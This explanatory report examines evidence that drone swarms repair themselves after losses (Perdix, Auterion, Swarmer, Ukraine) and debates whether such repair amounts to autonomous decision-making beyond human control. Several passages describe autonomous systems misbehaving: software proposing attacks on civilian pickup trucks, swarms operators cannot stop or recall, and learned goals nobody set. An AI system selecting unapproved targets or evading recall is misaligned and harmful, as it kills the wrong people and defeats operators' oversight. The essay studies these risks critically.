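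The Pentagon's video does not settle whether the swarm repaired itself. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs*, it shows the drones flying in a line, a horseshoe and a circle. International Business Times' *Military Drones* puts the circle at 100 metres across. If all 103 drones were evenly spaced around it, they were about 3 metres apart. Losing one would leave a 6-metre gap, which the others could close by each moving slightly. That would be hard to see on video. An engineer could easily find it in the drones' position records, but the Pentagon's announcement included only the video and a fact sheet.

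A CBS crew was also there, and in 60 Minutes' *Military Drones* someone counts 104 drones just after the launch, one more than the official total. The difference could be a lost drone or a miscount. At the end of the flight, Roper is confident that Perdix has passed its final test, although "reams of data" have yet to be analyzed. The only evidence outsiders have that the swarm healed itself is his office's statement.

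The operators' role is better documented. They call "plays", such as watching over a field, and the drones decide how to carry them out. According to the fact sheet, operators can predict what the swarm will do because the drones cannot change their plays. This is true of the mission but not of each drone's movements. An operator who orders a search of a field can be sure that the swarm won't follow a passing car, but can't tell which drone will be above the gate in two minutes.

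### A low battery near Delhi

The Indian trial is better evidence of repair because the report describes a specific loss and the response to it. Tashi Network, which makes coordination software, and DroneVerse, which supplies drones, ran the trial over 72 hours. The drone with the low battery left during a search-and-rescue exercise.

This loss was easy to handle because a drone with a low battery can signal that it is leaving and return with its pictures. The simulated battlefield covered only 20,000 square metres. If it was square, its opposite corners were 200 metres apart, close enough for most drones' radios to reach across it. The exercise tested whether drones could reassign a task, but it was a weak test of whether they could detect a loss, and it barely tested whether they could reconnect a split network.

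Business Standard does not report how many drones took part, so it is hard to judge how much the survivors had to do. Losing one drone from a group of four gives each survivor a third more ground to cover, compared with about 5% more in a group of twenty.

Human approval was part of a different exercise, a simulated attack in which no drone was reported to have dropped out. The reported results therefore don't show whether a drone replacing a failed, approved attacker would have needed new approval. A commander would want to know that before using the system.

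Tashi reported that the drones in its trial shared a plan and redrew their search areas when one of them left. Software can do this by recalculating boundaries whenever the number of drones changes. Tashi's chief executive, Amar Bedi, said the trial marked a move "from remote-controlled fleets to thinking swarms". The repair is useful whether or not it counts as thinking, and Bedi also said that humans stay in the loop "for intent".

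### Five drones and a tank

In August 2026, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg described a demonstration that Auterion had staged on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of her article, gives the details. Five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. An operator used the picture from the lead drone's camera to select five points on a working British Cold War tank, then lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own point, and struck the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives.

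All five members of the swarm arrived, so it had nothing to repair. If one had crashed on the way, the other four could still have hit the tank without changing course, which would have shown endurance rather than self-repair.

Auterion claims more than this for its Nemyx software, which is supposed to send another drone to a lost drone's target. According to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the drones exchange "heartbeat" messages, much like the hellos in a mesh network, and share their positions and targets. That is enough information for one drone to take over another's target. To demonstrate this, Auterion would have to bring down a drone after the operator had assigned the targets and let observers see which of the others changed course.

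Auterion has shown that it can fly larger groups. Janes reports that the company flew a swarm of 20 drones in Hawaii in November 2025 and one of 10 in Munich the following month. Auterion has since controlled two swarms of 11 drones at the same time. Early in 2026, its drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in Florida with real explosives. According to Auterion, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach.

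The Florida strike helped launch Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 participants. In a June 2026 round, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian pickup trucks parked outside the operating area, and human commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official, who did not name the companies responsible, thought the software had relied on its training to recognise white pickups of another make in a desert.

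A drone that takes over a lost drone's moving target could make the same mistake. In June, people caught the error because the drones had to propose their targets first. If a swarm treats a takeover as already approved, nobody has a chance to catch the error.

In Lockheed Martin's test, drones formed a barrier in front of an approaching swarm and kept recalculating their positions as the attackers moved. The company reports that the barrier "remained effective" after two drones temporarily lost their connection. This was a mild loss, and the two drones may have stayed in place the whole time, leaving no gap in the barrier.

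Better evidence may come from Britain. By September 2026 the Army had spent eight weeks experimenting with its eight-drone test bed, and Dstl says more trials will follow in 2026 and 2027. These trials will go further than any of the demonstrations above if the testers remove drones without warning and publish how the remaining drones respond.

### Small groups in combat over Ukraine

Combat involves the sudden losses that these trials lacked. Swarmer says its software, which lets Ukrainian drones coordinate which one attacks first, has been used in combat since April 2024. In an AFP report carried by The Standard, Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, described two ways to use it. The software can fly several drones to an area, where pilots take over and attack manually, or operators can choose the targets and leave the strikes to the drones. Fink said the technology was "definitely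 not at the point" where it could be trusted to judge what a valid target is.

Fink and Westlake (2026) report in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions, or about 110 a day over two and a half years. But "supported" is a broad word that might include a single drone navigating without GPS. The total doesn't show how many missions involved a group, or how often one drone went down and another took over its job. They also describe software that helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on its position, load and chances of survival. An operator then confirms the target.

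Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a blog post by the analyst Artem Veselov, makes the most direct claim of self-repair in combat. Veselov writes that drones using Styx, a Swarmer system, can divide up scouting and attacking, react to losses and change their routes without a human command for each decision. He cites no mission in which this happened. He also thinks the scale is still small, mentioning groups of three, eight and 25 drones, and concludes that neither Ukraine nor Russia has fielded true swarms at scale.

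Ukrainian officials have been more guarded than the company. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP in May 2026 that drone swarms were "in the testing phase" and that there was a lot he could not say. Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, described projects as growing but not yet large. Yaroslav Azhnyuk called swarms "totally overhyped", though he is hardly neutral, since his company, The Fourth Law, sells navigation modules for individual drones.

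These accounts can all be true. Small groups of drones may fly every day with some coordination while the ministry is still testing much more capable swarms. No public account describes a combat mission in enough detail to show how the other drones responded when one was lost.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly without GPS to an area the operator marks on a map. Software calculates routes for the whole group that keep the drones from colliding. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies them by hand only in the last minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

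Drones that fit that description need not respond when one of them is lost. If one goes down with its cargo, the others can continue on their own routes, and the operator may have to send a replacement. The system saves pilots' time, but the ministry does not claim that it repairs itself.

The ministry doesn't name the developer. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, has a system called Pasika for controlling groups of drones. Here too, one person's ability to manage many drones isn't evidence that the drones can take over from one another.

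### Attacking without approval is a separate matter

Self-repair and attacking without human approval are separate capabilities, though they are easy to confuse. A swarm can divide a lost member's search area among the remaining drones while a person approves every attack, and a drone can choose its own target without being part of a swarm.

The most widely repeated findings about autonomy in Ukraine come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 and based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It found that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", that people still made the decisions to attack, and that swarming had reached only small-scale experiments. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated these findings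 in April 2026, which can make them look like a fresh assessment.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated at the time that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5% (Breaking Defense, 2025). In a second CSIS study in April 2026, she concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, the V2U. She inferred this from recovered hardware and from how the drones behaved.

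The older CSIS finding may have been wrong even when it was published. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight, after someone switched them to a "Terminator mode". The test reportedly took place around mid-2024, months before CSIS published its study.

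Experts also disagree about how far coordination has come. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) calls software that selects targets and directs force a "fielded capability" in both Ukraine and Russia. In March 2026, Small Wars Journal relayed the view that both countries were close to a coordinated attack swarm but that "none got there yet". Part of the disagreement may be about where the coordination happens. Software at a headquarters can direct a hundred drones that never communicate with each other, but if the link to headquarters fails, those drones cannot reassign a lost drone's task among themselves.

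### A thousand drones over Sydney

The largest loss in the table happened at the Sydney light show. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), by Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, calls the fleet a "thousand-strong swarm", but when 89 drones dropped out, the others did not fill their places in the picture.

Mejias and Roberts argue that an autonomous aircraft in trouble must observe its surroundings, choose the least risky place to land and get there safely. This would protect the people underneath, and a self-repairing swarm needs this ability too. But it is separate from self-repair, which concerns what the other aircraft do when one fails.

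The accident also exposes a weakness in the trials. Radio interference, the reported cause, affected dozens of drones at once, whereas in the Delhi search only one drone left and the others still worked. Spare drones protect well against separate failures, but interference can disable the spares along with the drones they are meant to replace. Enemy jamming in war can do the same, so a swarm may handle it badly even if it copes well with one flat battery.

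### Why the evidence is thin

Most of what is publicly known comes from organizations with a reason to sound confident. Auterion and Tashi want customers, Swarmer is listed on the stock exchange, and the Pentagon was presenting Perdix to the public. These motives don't make their accounts false, but a company gains little by publishing a failed repair, and an army at war has good reason to hide its flight records from the enemy. Armed forces may therefore have much better evidence than the public does, whether it shows that self-repair works or that it fails.

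Loose use of the word "swarm" makes the evidence for self-repair look stronger than it is. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and attacked bomber bases with them. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes the operation as a step beyond a mass launch because the drones could recognise aircraft when their signal failed. Veselov considers it a success of human planning, with no collective intelligence among the drones. Listing it as a swarm attack might lead readers to assume that the drones could take over for one another.

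Repetition can mislead in a similar way. RTVI's Russian-language report *Bloomberg* and InternetUA both describe the five drones and the tank, but they are retelling Manson's article, so all three count as one observation.

*Towards applied swarm robotics* (Kegeleirs and Birattari, 2025) reviews why robot swarms had found so little practical use and states that nobody had reported a commercial or industrial deployment. It criticises researchers for often assuming that a swarm will tolerate faults without verifying it. Many experiments leave out communication between robots, or reduce it to detecting that a neighbour is nearby. Laboratory robots also tend to work close together, while a search over a real landscape would spread them out. A repair rule that works when every robot has several neighbours within reach may fail in a valley where a drone has only one.

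Kegeleirs and Birattari also warn of a "deployment gap", in which software that works on one kind of robot may fail on another. So even if Nemyx replaces a lost quadcopter in a Maryland demonstration, a buyer who installs it on fixed-wing drones, which can't stop and hover, needs to test it again.

Mathematical proof could in principle make up for missing trials, but the number of situations to check grows too fast as drones are added. If each drone can be in 10 different states, a swarm of six has a million possible combinations, and a swarm the size of Perdix has 10 to the power of 103. Some methods avoid listing every combination, but Kegeleirs and Birattari point out that these have other drawbacks, such as requiring much expert knowledge or checking only the software.

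The remaining option is repeated testing. A single success is weak evidence, because a repair that works only half the time will still succeed in half of all one-off demonstrations. To be 95% confident that a repair works at least 95 times out of 100, a tester needs 59 successes in a row under the same conditions, with no failures left out. At 20 minutes a flight, this would take about 20 hours of flying. The Indian trial lasted 72 hours, and its report describes one repair.

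## Is self-repair independent decision-making?

Better trials would show how reliably swarms repair themselves, but people who agreed on every result could still disagree about whether a repair is the swarm's own decision. When drone C takes over strip S1, one person sees software carrying out an order, while another sees a machine doing something no person chose. A third wants to know what the task was before answering.

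### The delegation view

On the delegation view, a swarm that repairs itself is still carrying out its orders. The operator sets the goal, such as searching a valley, and the software works out how to reach it using rules that people wrote. Internet routers have worked this way for decades. When a cable breaks, they send an email by another path, and people don't regard this as making decisions for the sender.

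Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that robot swarms "ultimately operate at the direction of human decision makers". They point out that the behaviour of animal swarms evolves, whereas people design a robot swarm to perform a task. They also consider direct control of each robot "both impossible and counterproductive", so people have to direct the swarm as a whole. If they are right, nobody could control a swarm by ordering each repair, so the lack of such orders doesn't show that the operator has lost control.

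Armed forces call this decentralised execution, in which a commander says what to achieve and leaves subordinates to work out how. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, applies the idea to drones. Enloe observes that a pilot who loses GPS can follow a coastline, and that a pilot in formation avoids hitting the leader without being told. A drone can be similarly self-reliant if it carries its own navigation and a few rules about its neighbours. Enloe takes those rules from "boids", Craig Reynolds's computer model of flocking, in which each member avoids collisions, adjusts its velocity and stays near the others.

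Enloe argues that designers can control the flock by controlling these three behaviours in each drone. No drone keeps track of all the others, so the flock can lose members without needing a new plan. Enloe accepts that the result may be less precise than central control, but considers that acceptable in war.

A comparison with soldiers makes the view harder to dismiss. If a sergeant dies and a corporal takes over the patrol, nobody says the patrol has started acting independently. The army trained the corporal to take over, and the patrol still has the same orders.

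### The lost-control view

People who hold the lost-control view accept that humans write the rules. They doubt that anyone can predict from the rules what the group will do, or that an operator can stop it in time if it does something harmful.

Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, sets out an argument from unpredictability. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. The members of a swarm react to one another all at once, so a small change in one can have a disproportionately large effect on the group.
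2. Nobody can therefore list everything the group might do. Even in simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on how the swarm starts, and weather and hardware quirks make real flights harder still to predict.
3. A programmer can't rule out harmful behaviour that nobody has foreseen, and neither can a supervisor who has the power to abort the mission.
4. So neither programming in advance nor human supervision removes the risk that an armed swarm will attack something it shouldn't.

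The endless swapping that can arise in the valley auction is a small example of the first step. No drone has a rule about swapping, but a change in the value of a second strip can start it.

Looking at the problem from the operator's side, Verbruggen argues that an operator can't command "the swarm" because it is an abstraction, and only its members exist physically. Operators instead influence the group's behaviour by changing the members' settings, steering a few of them, or adding simulated objects such as virtual predators. Programmers also work indirectly, making small adjustments until the group does what they want.

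Even a ready-made play, such as searching a field, reflects what its designers intended, which may not be what the operator wants that day. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders using Aegis, a naval system, create rules for each mission, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire. Operators of Patriot, a land-based system, choose from preprogrammed modes. An operator who picks a play for a swarm is more like a Patriot operator, and gets whatever repair rules come with the play.

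Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", as Moyes explains in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). The word "individual" matters for self-repair because a swarm that reassigns targets after a loss changes individual attacks, even if the overall operation goes ahead as planned. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) reports fears that huge numbers of armed mini-drones could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Such scale would also make repair harder to supervise, since nobody could approve every reassignment in a swarm of thousands.

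The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a trade-off in which decentralised swarms hold up best against electromagnetic attack but give people less control. A swarm that can repair itself without outside communication is hard for an enemy to stop, and may be hard for its operator to stop for the same reason.

### The case-by-case view

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and attacking targets the critical functions of a weapon. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites the ICRC's finding of "broad agreement among States on the need to retain human control" over these functions. By this standard, sending F's pictures through C needs no more human attention than a phone switching masts, while taking over an attack might need a great deal.

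However, judging a repair only by the function it restores can be misleading. A repaired route may carry the order that calls off an attack, and a drone that takes over an attack may do exactly what the operator specified, down to the target vehicle. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a test based on how the whole system relates to people.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to do it, so the process does not respond to reasons. In brainwashing, the process is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat people and the machines they use as one such process, and set two conditions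 for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. A good record does not prove that a system does this. One of their examples is image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but did so by looking for the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

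We can apply this to a repair by asking what C would do if the facts were different. C takes over S1 because a walker may be lying there. If C would keep out of the way of a rescue helicopter hovering over S1, and would stop if the operator called off the search, then the repair responds to at least those reasons. If C would carry on regardless, it might still find the walker, but it would be searching whether or not anyone still had a reason to.

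Tracing means that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person who designed or used the system and could understand both what it might do and that others might hold them responsible. The model case is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive properly at the moment of the crash but chose earlier to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the crash would trace back to that person instead.

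The relevant reasons can be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's, so a swarm under meaningful human control could act against the operator's wishes, for example by not crossing into another country's airspace. It can also do great harm if the people whose reasons it responds to want harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the two conditions as necessary for control, but do not claim that meeting them makes a system good.

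### Is choosing the means a decision?

On the delegation view, the operator made the decision by ordering the search, and working out which drone should search S1 is a calculation. Critics answer that the means can matter as much as the end. After D crashed, E and F could restore contact only by leaving the ground they were searching, and the walker might have been below F.

Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in a valley, which is a problem for defenders who reply that an operator who wanted F to stay put should have said so. Human subordinates fill gaps in an order because they understand what it is for. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that machines could not understand orders this way. Some software has improved greatly since then, but comparing a bid of 8 with a bid of 2 in an auction still involves no understanding of why anyone is searching.

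This weakens the comparison with the corporal and the pilot. A pilot keeps clear of the leader because the pilot knows what a collision would do, whereas a drone keeps clear because it follows a rule someone wrote. Supporters of the delegation view can point out that the drone brings no purpose of its own to the task, as their view requires. Their opponents can reply that the drone can't notice when following the order has stopped making sense.

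Even people who promote swarms use the word "decide". Hälterlein quotes an account of the Perdix test, credited to the Pentagon office that ran it, in which the drones "collectively decide that a mission has been accomplished" and fly on to the next one. (The same account mentions that a few drones appeared to crash, which the Pentagon left out of its announcement.)

The label matters less than whether the options differ in a way that a person would have wanted to consider. Someone who sends an email doesn't care which cables carry it, and an operator searching the valley is unlikely to mind whether C or E photographs S1. But someone who approved an attack on one vehicle would care very much if the replacement drone hit another. The comparison with a router is therefore apt for the email and probably for the search, but not for the attack.

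Knowing that a swarm chose "only the means" is also of little use without knowing how broad the order was. Searching S1 is a means to searching the valley, which is a means to finding the walker. Whether the operator orders the drones to find the walker or to photograph S1 and S2, the software chooses only the means, but the first order leaves it choices, such as where to search, that the operator has already made in the second.

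### Is it enough to know the range of outcomes?

If C, E and F have to cover two strips, with a different drone on each, there are six possible plans, because there are three choices for S1 and then two for S2. An operator could check that each of the six is acceptable. With 20 surviving drones and three strips, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 plans, but the operator only needs to know that every plan sends one drone to each strip and keeps all the drones inside the valley. On the delegation view, controlling a swarm requires this kind of knowledge.

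Critics object that the real range is wider than the designers intended. If messages fail, each of the three drones might take S1, S2 or neither, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, including the case in which C and F both search S1. In a swarm whose members react to each other in more complicated ways, nobody may be able to count the possibilities.

The best reply is that some limits hold however the drones interact. If each drone's software keeps it inside the valley, the swarm can't leave, and engineers can check this one drone at a time. A rule that only one drone may search each strip is less reliable because it depends on messages getting through. Actions that are acceptable individually can also add up to harm. If each drone may hover over a house for a minute, twenty drones taking turns can watch the house for twenty minutes, and testing a single drone would not reveal this.

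An operator can therefore know the range of possible harms fairly well when each drone can avoid them by itself, but much less well when several drones produce them together. Some critics ask only that operators know the range. Article 36 (2025) wants a requirement that users adequately understand a weapon and its potential effects in the context of use. A user can meet that requirement without knowing which effects will occur.

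Each side has also conceded something. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules lead to group behaviour. Verbruggen accepts that verifying a swarm's behaviour is not fundamentally impossible and that researchers may yet solve the problem. The Lowy Institute goes further than Verbruggen, stating that nobody can validate and verify the collective behaviour of swarms. That claim is too broad to cover a fixed succession rule, because the operator knows its result before take-off. Hälterlein generally reserves the word "swarm" for self-organised groups, so his argument doesn't necessarily apply to a group that repairs itself through a leader or a fixed list.

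The argument from unpredictability is also incomplete. If nobody could have foreseen a repair, people did not fully control the outcome, but that doesn't mean the swarm decided it. A roll of a die is unpredictable too, and nobody thinks the die decides. Verbruggen notes that engineers even build randomness into the members' rules so that the members don't all do the same thing at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. An operator can't blame a swarm either, provided the operator knew roughly what results were possible.

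### Does permission given beforehand count as control?

Most self-repair happens under permission that someone gave in advance. Hälterlein quotes a defence of advance permission for weapons, which says that a person who has defined the types of target "decides earlier" how the system will carry out its tasks. But the facts may change after the person has decided, as when a bus pulls up beside a target.

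Some scholars therefore want a person to make a decision close to the time of each attack. Others think that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe both positions and argue that a person's presence does not guarantee control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but has little control. If a swarm asked its operator to approve 40 reassignments in a minute, the operator would have a second and a half for each. Someone who thought through a narrow permission the evening before might exercise more judgement.

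An operator can be responsible for a swarm without being in control of it, though people sometimes argue otherwise. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to give up control. Similarly, an operator who permits repairs in advance can be answerable for a repair that nobody controls when it happens.

Whether the permission also gives control depends on how closely the repair follows the facts that justified granting it. A drone that calls off its attack when it detects a bus responds to one of those facts. An expiry time is a cruder substitute because it stops the drone when the operator's information is likely to be out of date, even if the drone has not detected any change.

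It also matters who set the limits and when. In a statement to United Nations talks, Article 36 (2019) distinguished "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, from "control in use". An operator who draws a boundary around the valley this morning is exercising control in use, whereas a repair rule that an engineer installed two years ago is control by design. An operator who doesn't know about that rule adds little control by starting the swarm.

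In *Regulating armed swarms*, Pollard judges a swarm from the moment a military decision-maker authorises its deployment. On that approach, an order to attack everyone who fits a description, such as all males of military age, could be unlawful before any drone takes off. If the order is wrong, self-repair will only make the swarm carry it out more reliably.

### Who answers for a result that no rule contains?

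In Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments, a robot with failed motors held a group of healthy robots in place, although no rule required any robot to stay with a broken one. Suppose the drones in the valley similarly hovered around a faulty neighbour while the walker died of cold.

Some people would see a responsibility gap here, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation where no moral agent is responsible. The engineers wrote rules that looked harmless, the operator gave a reasonable order, and a drone cannot be blamed. Verbruggen insists that people must be fully accountable for what such systems do, but questions whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator struggling to control the swarm.

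Defenders of delegation can reply that people already answer for results nobody planned. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed as the first crowds adjusted their steps to its movement. Neither the engineers nor the pedestrians intended the sway, but the engineers still had to fix the bridge.

This reply works better for compensation than for blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that some kinds of legal liability require little more than having caused the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court might therefore order someone to pay compensation for the walker's death without being able to convict anyone.

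The next step under the tracing condition is to ask who could have known about the effect. Bjerknes and Winfield published their results in 2013, so designers who never tested for it would need to justify that omission. If the designers had tested for it and warned the operator, who flew the swarm anyway, responsibility would trace to the operator.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a pilot's aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow the right action in an emergency, and may be responsible for an accident if they don't. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, that person may be responsible. The designers must not make the system impossible for users to check. By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to blame an operator for how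 a swarm responds to losing D if nobody had given the operator a way to find out beforehand.

If nobody could have known, responsibility cannot be traced to anyone, and by this account the swarm was not under meaningful human control. That conclusion still leaves nobody responsible for the walker's death, but it is a reason not to use such a swarm where lives depend on it.

Hälterlein objects to treating the matter as a choice between human control and machine autonomy. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, he describes agency as "distributed, collective, and emergent" across people and machines, and argues that the dangers multiply when people look only at the humans or only at the machines. But the walker's family can't sue a distributed agency. Hälterlein says he doesn't want to abandon legal judgement of swarms, but he leaves open how the law should adapt.

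### Two meanings of autonomy

Part of the dispute comes from the word "autonomy". Engineers use it to mean acting without help, while philosophers often use it to mean governing oneself, which includes setting one's own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the first sense, because it works without help but doesn't choose its task. A prisoner who depends on guards for every meal can still be autonomous in the second sense, because prisoners can choose their own goals.

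According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a US Air Force official who oversaw the Perdix programme said that the drones "are going to do their own thing". Readers could take this in either sense, but only the engineers' sense applies, because the drones could not change the play that the operator had called.

Self-repair makes a swarm more autonomous in the engineers' sense almost by definition, because the swarm needs less help after a loss. None of the repairs in the trials and combat reports shows a swarm setting its own goals. People who disagree about whether a self-repairing swarm is autonomous may therefore agree about everything it does and simply define the word differently.

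Even so, the lost-control view is more than a confusion over words, because most of the arguments for it require only autonomy in the engineers' sense. A swarm with no goals of its own can still kill the wrong person, and knowing that it was only following rules doesn't help an operator who can't stop it.

### What would show that a swarm sets its own goals?

Surprising behaviour would not be enough to show independent decision-making, because errors and badly chosen scores can also cause it. Disobedience would not be enough either, because it can result from following a rule. For example, E might ignore a recall because the recall has a lower number than E's current order.

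Stronger evidence would be a swarm that kept pursuing an aim its orders did not call for, and found new ways to pursue it when someone blocked the old ones. Investigators would also have to show that no rule, score or training penalty could explain the behaviour. Suppose that after D's crash the other drones stay close together near the station instead of searching. They might seem to be putting their own safety first. An engineer could test this by removing the points that the software awards for staying connected. If the drones then spread out, those points, which a person had set, explain why they stayed together.

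Learned software makes the test harder. If drones that strayed during training often crashed, and the training penalised crashes, the software might have learned to stay near the station even when that is no safer. The software that learned to look for snow went wrong in much the same way. In a weak sense, the swarm would then have a goal nobody gave it, and engineers might struggle to find the cause.

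Full self-government requires more than having a goal that the designers did not intend. An autonomous person can examine an aim and endorse it or give it up. Fischer and Ravizza similarly argue that people are responsible for their actions only if they see that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. Routing tables and auctions have nothing like these abilities. A swarm could therefore depart from everything its makers wanted without being autonomous in this sense, and its lack of autonomy would not make it less dangerous.

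### Could a swarm be an agent as a group?

A swarm might make decisions as a whole even if no single drone does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act on its representations to satisfy those motivations. Simple machines can meet this definition, and List and Pettit's example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

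A swarm with a shared map, a list of tasks and an auction arguably qualifies as an independent decision-maker. Self-repair strengthens the case, because the swarm keeps pursuing the same aim when it loses members, much as a company does when employees leave. A flock whose members only react to their neighbours is a weaker candidate, since it may have no shared picture of the world and no shared aim.

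List and Pettit also show that a group's conclusion can differ from what most of its members would conclude. Suppose three drones detect a shape on a hillside, and the rule is to alert the rescuers if the shape is warm and has a human outline.

| Drone | Warm? | Human outline? | Both, so alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

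The swarm sends an alert if the drones vote on each feature and then apply the rule, but not if they vote on the alert itself. List and Pettit think cases like this show why talk of a group's own judgement is more than shorthand for what its members think. But an engineer chose which vote the drones would hold, and that choice determined whether the rescuers got an alert. A result can therefore belong to the group in their sense and still depend on a person's choice.

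Verbruggen's point that only the members physically exist is compatible with group agency. List and Pettit accept that a group agent consists only of its members and how they are organised, which is equally true of a company. A split is a harder case for group agency, because when D's crash cuts off E and F, one agent seems to become two, and the smaller one may still be following an order that the operator has withdrawn.

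List and Pettit hold that an agent is responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A swarm choosing between two targets faces such a choice, and its software may determine the result. But the software described in these studies can't judge whether either attack would be wrong. A company can make such judgements because its members are people.

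In the conference paper *Robotic swarms, the military, and the question of (more-than-)human control*, Hälterlein asks whether agency lies with the swarm or with people and machines together. The difference matters for blame because a group of six drones has no member who can tell right from wrong, but a group that also includes their operator and engineers does.

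## How to judge a particular repair

A tester or investigator can judge a repair without deciding whether the swarm is an agent. The rules and proposals that governments and humanitarian organisations have written for autonomous weapons help in judging some repairs. But they mostly concern attacks, so they give little guidance on repairs in which a drone relays a picture or searches an extra strip of a valley.

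### American policy and legal reviews

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed machines that people operate remotely, but not to a search by unarmed drones.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains the Directive's categories. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats have said this phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

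The two categories differ in who selects the target. A drone that takes over an attack on a tank the operator selected is still a semi-autonomous weapon, but if it picks a different tank, it has acted as an autonomous weapon. Re-routing messages does not change a weapon's category.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days. According to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post article, no new version had appeared by the end of September. A legal reviewer should check which version is in force.

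*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If monitoring did replace approval, an operator could prevent a bad takeover only if they heard about it in time.

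Many countries must also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway.

A review that covers only a single drone will miss what the swarm does after losing one, so the reviewer also needs the repair rules, which can change with a software update. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 US memo on counter-drone weapons that tells the armed services not to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. An update that lets one drone take over another's target should count as such a change, because it can alter who or what gets hit. The memo also says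 legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewer has the required information. That leaves little time for new flight tests, so the developer should have the results ready beforehand.

### The United Nations talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

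Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair explained that its characterisation of these weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The text treats a "specific group of targets" differently, and the chair said this means a group that the people behind the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets and the system picks from it, the system falls within the characterisation.

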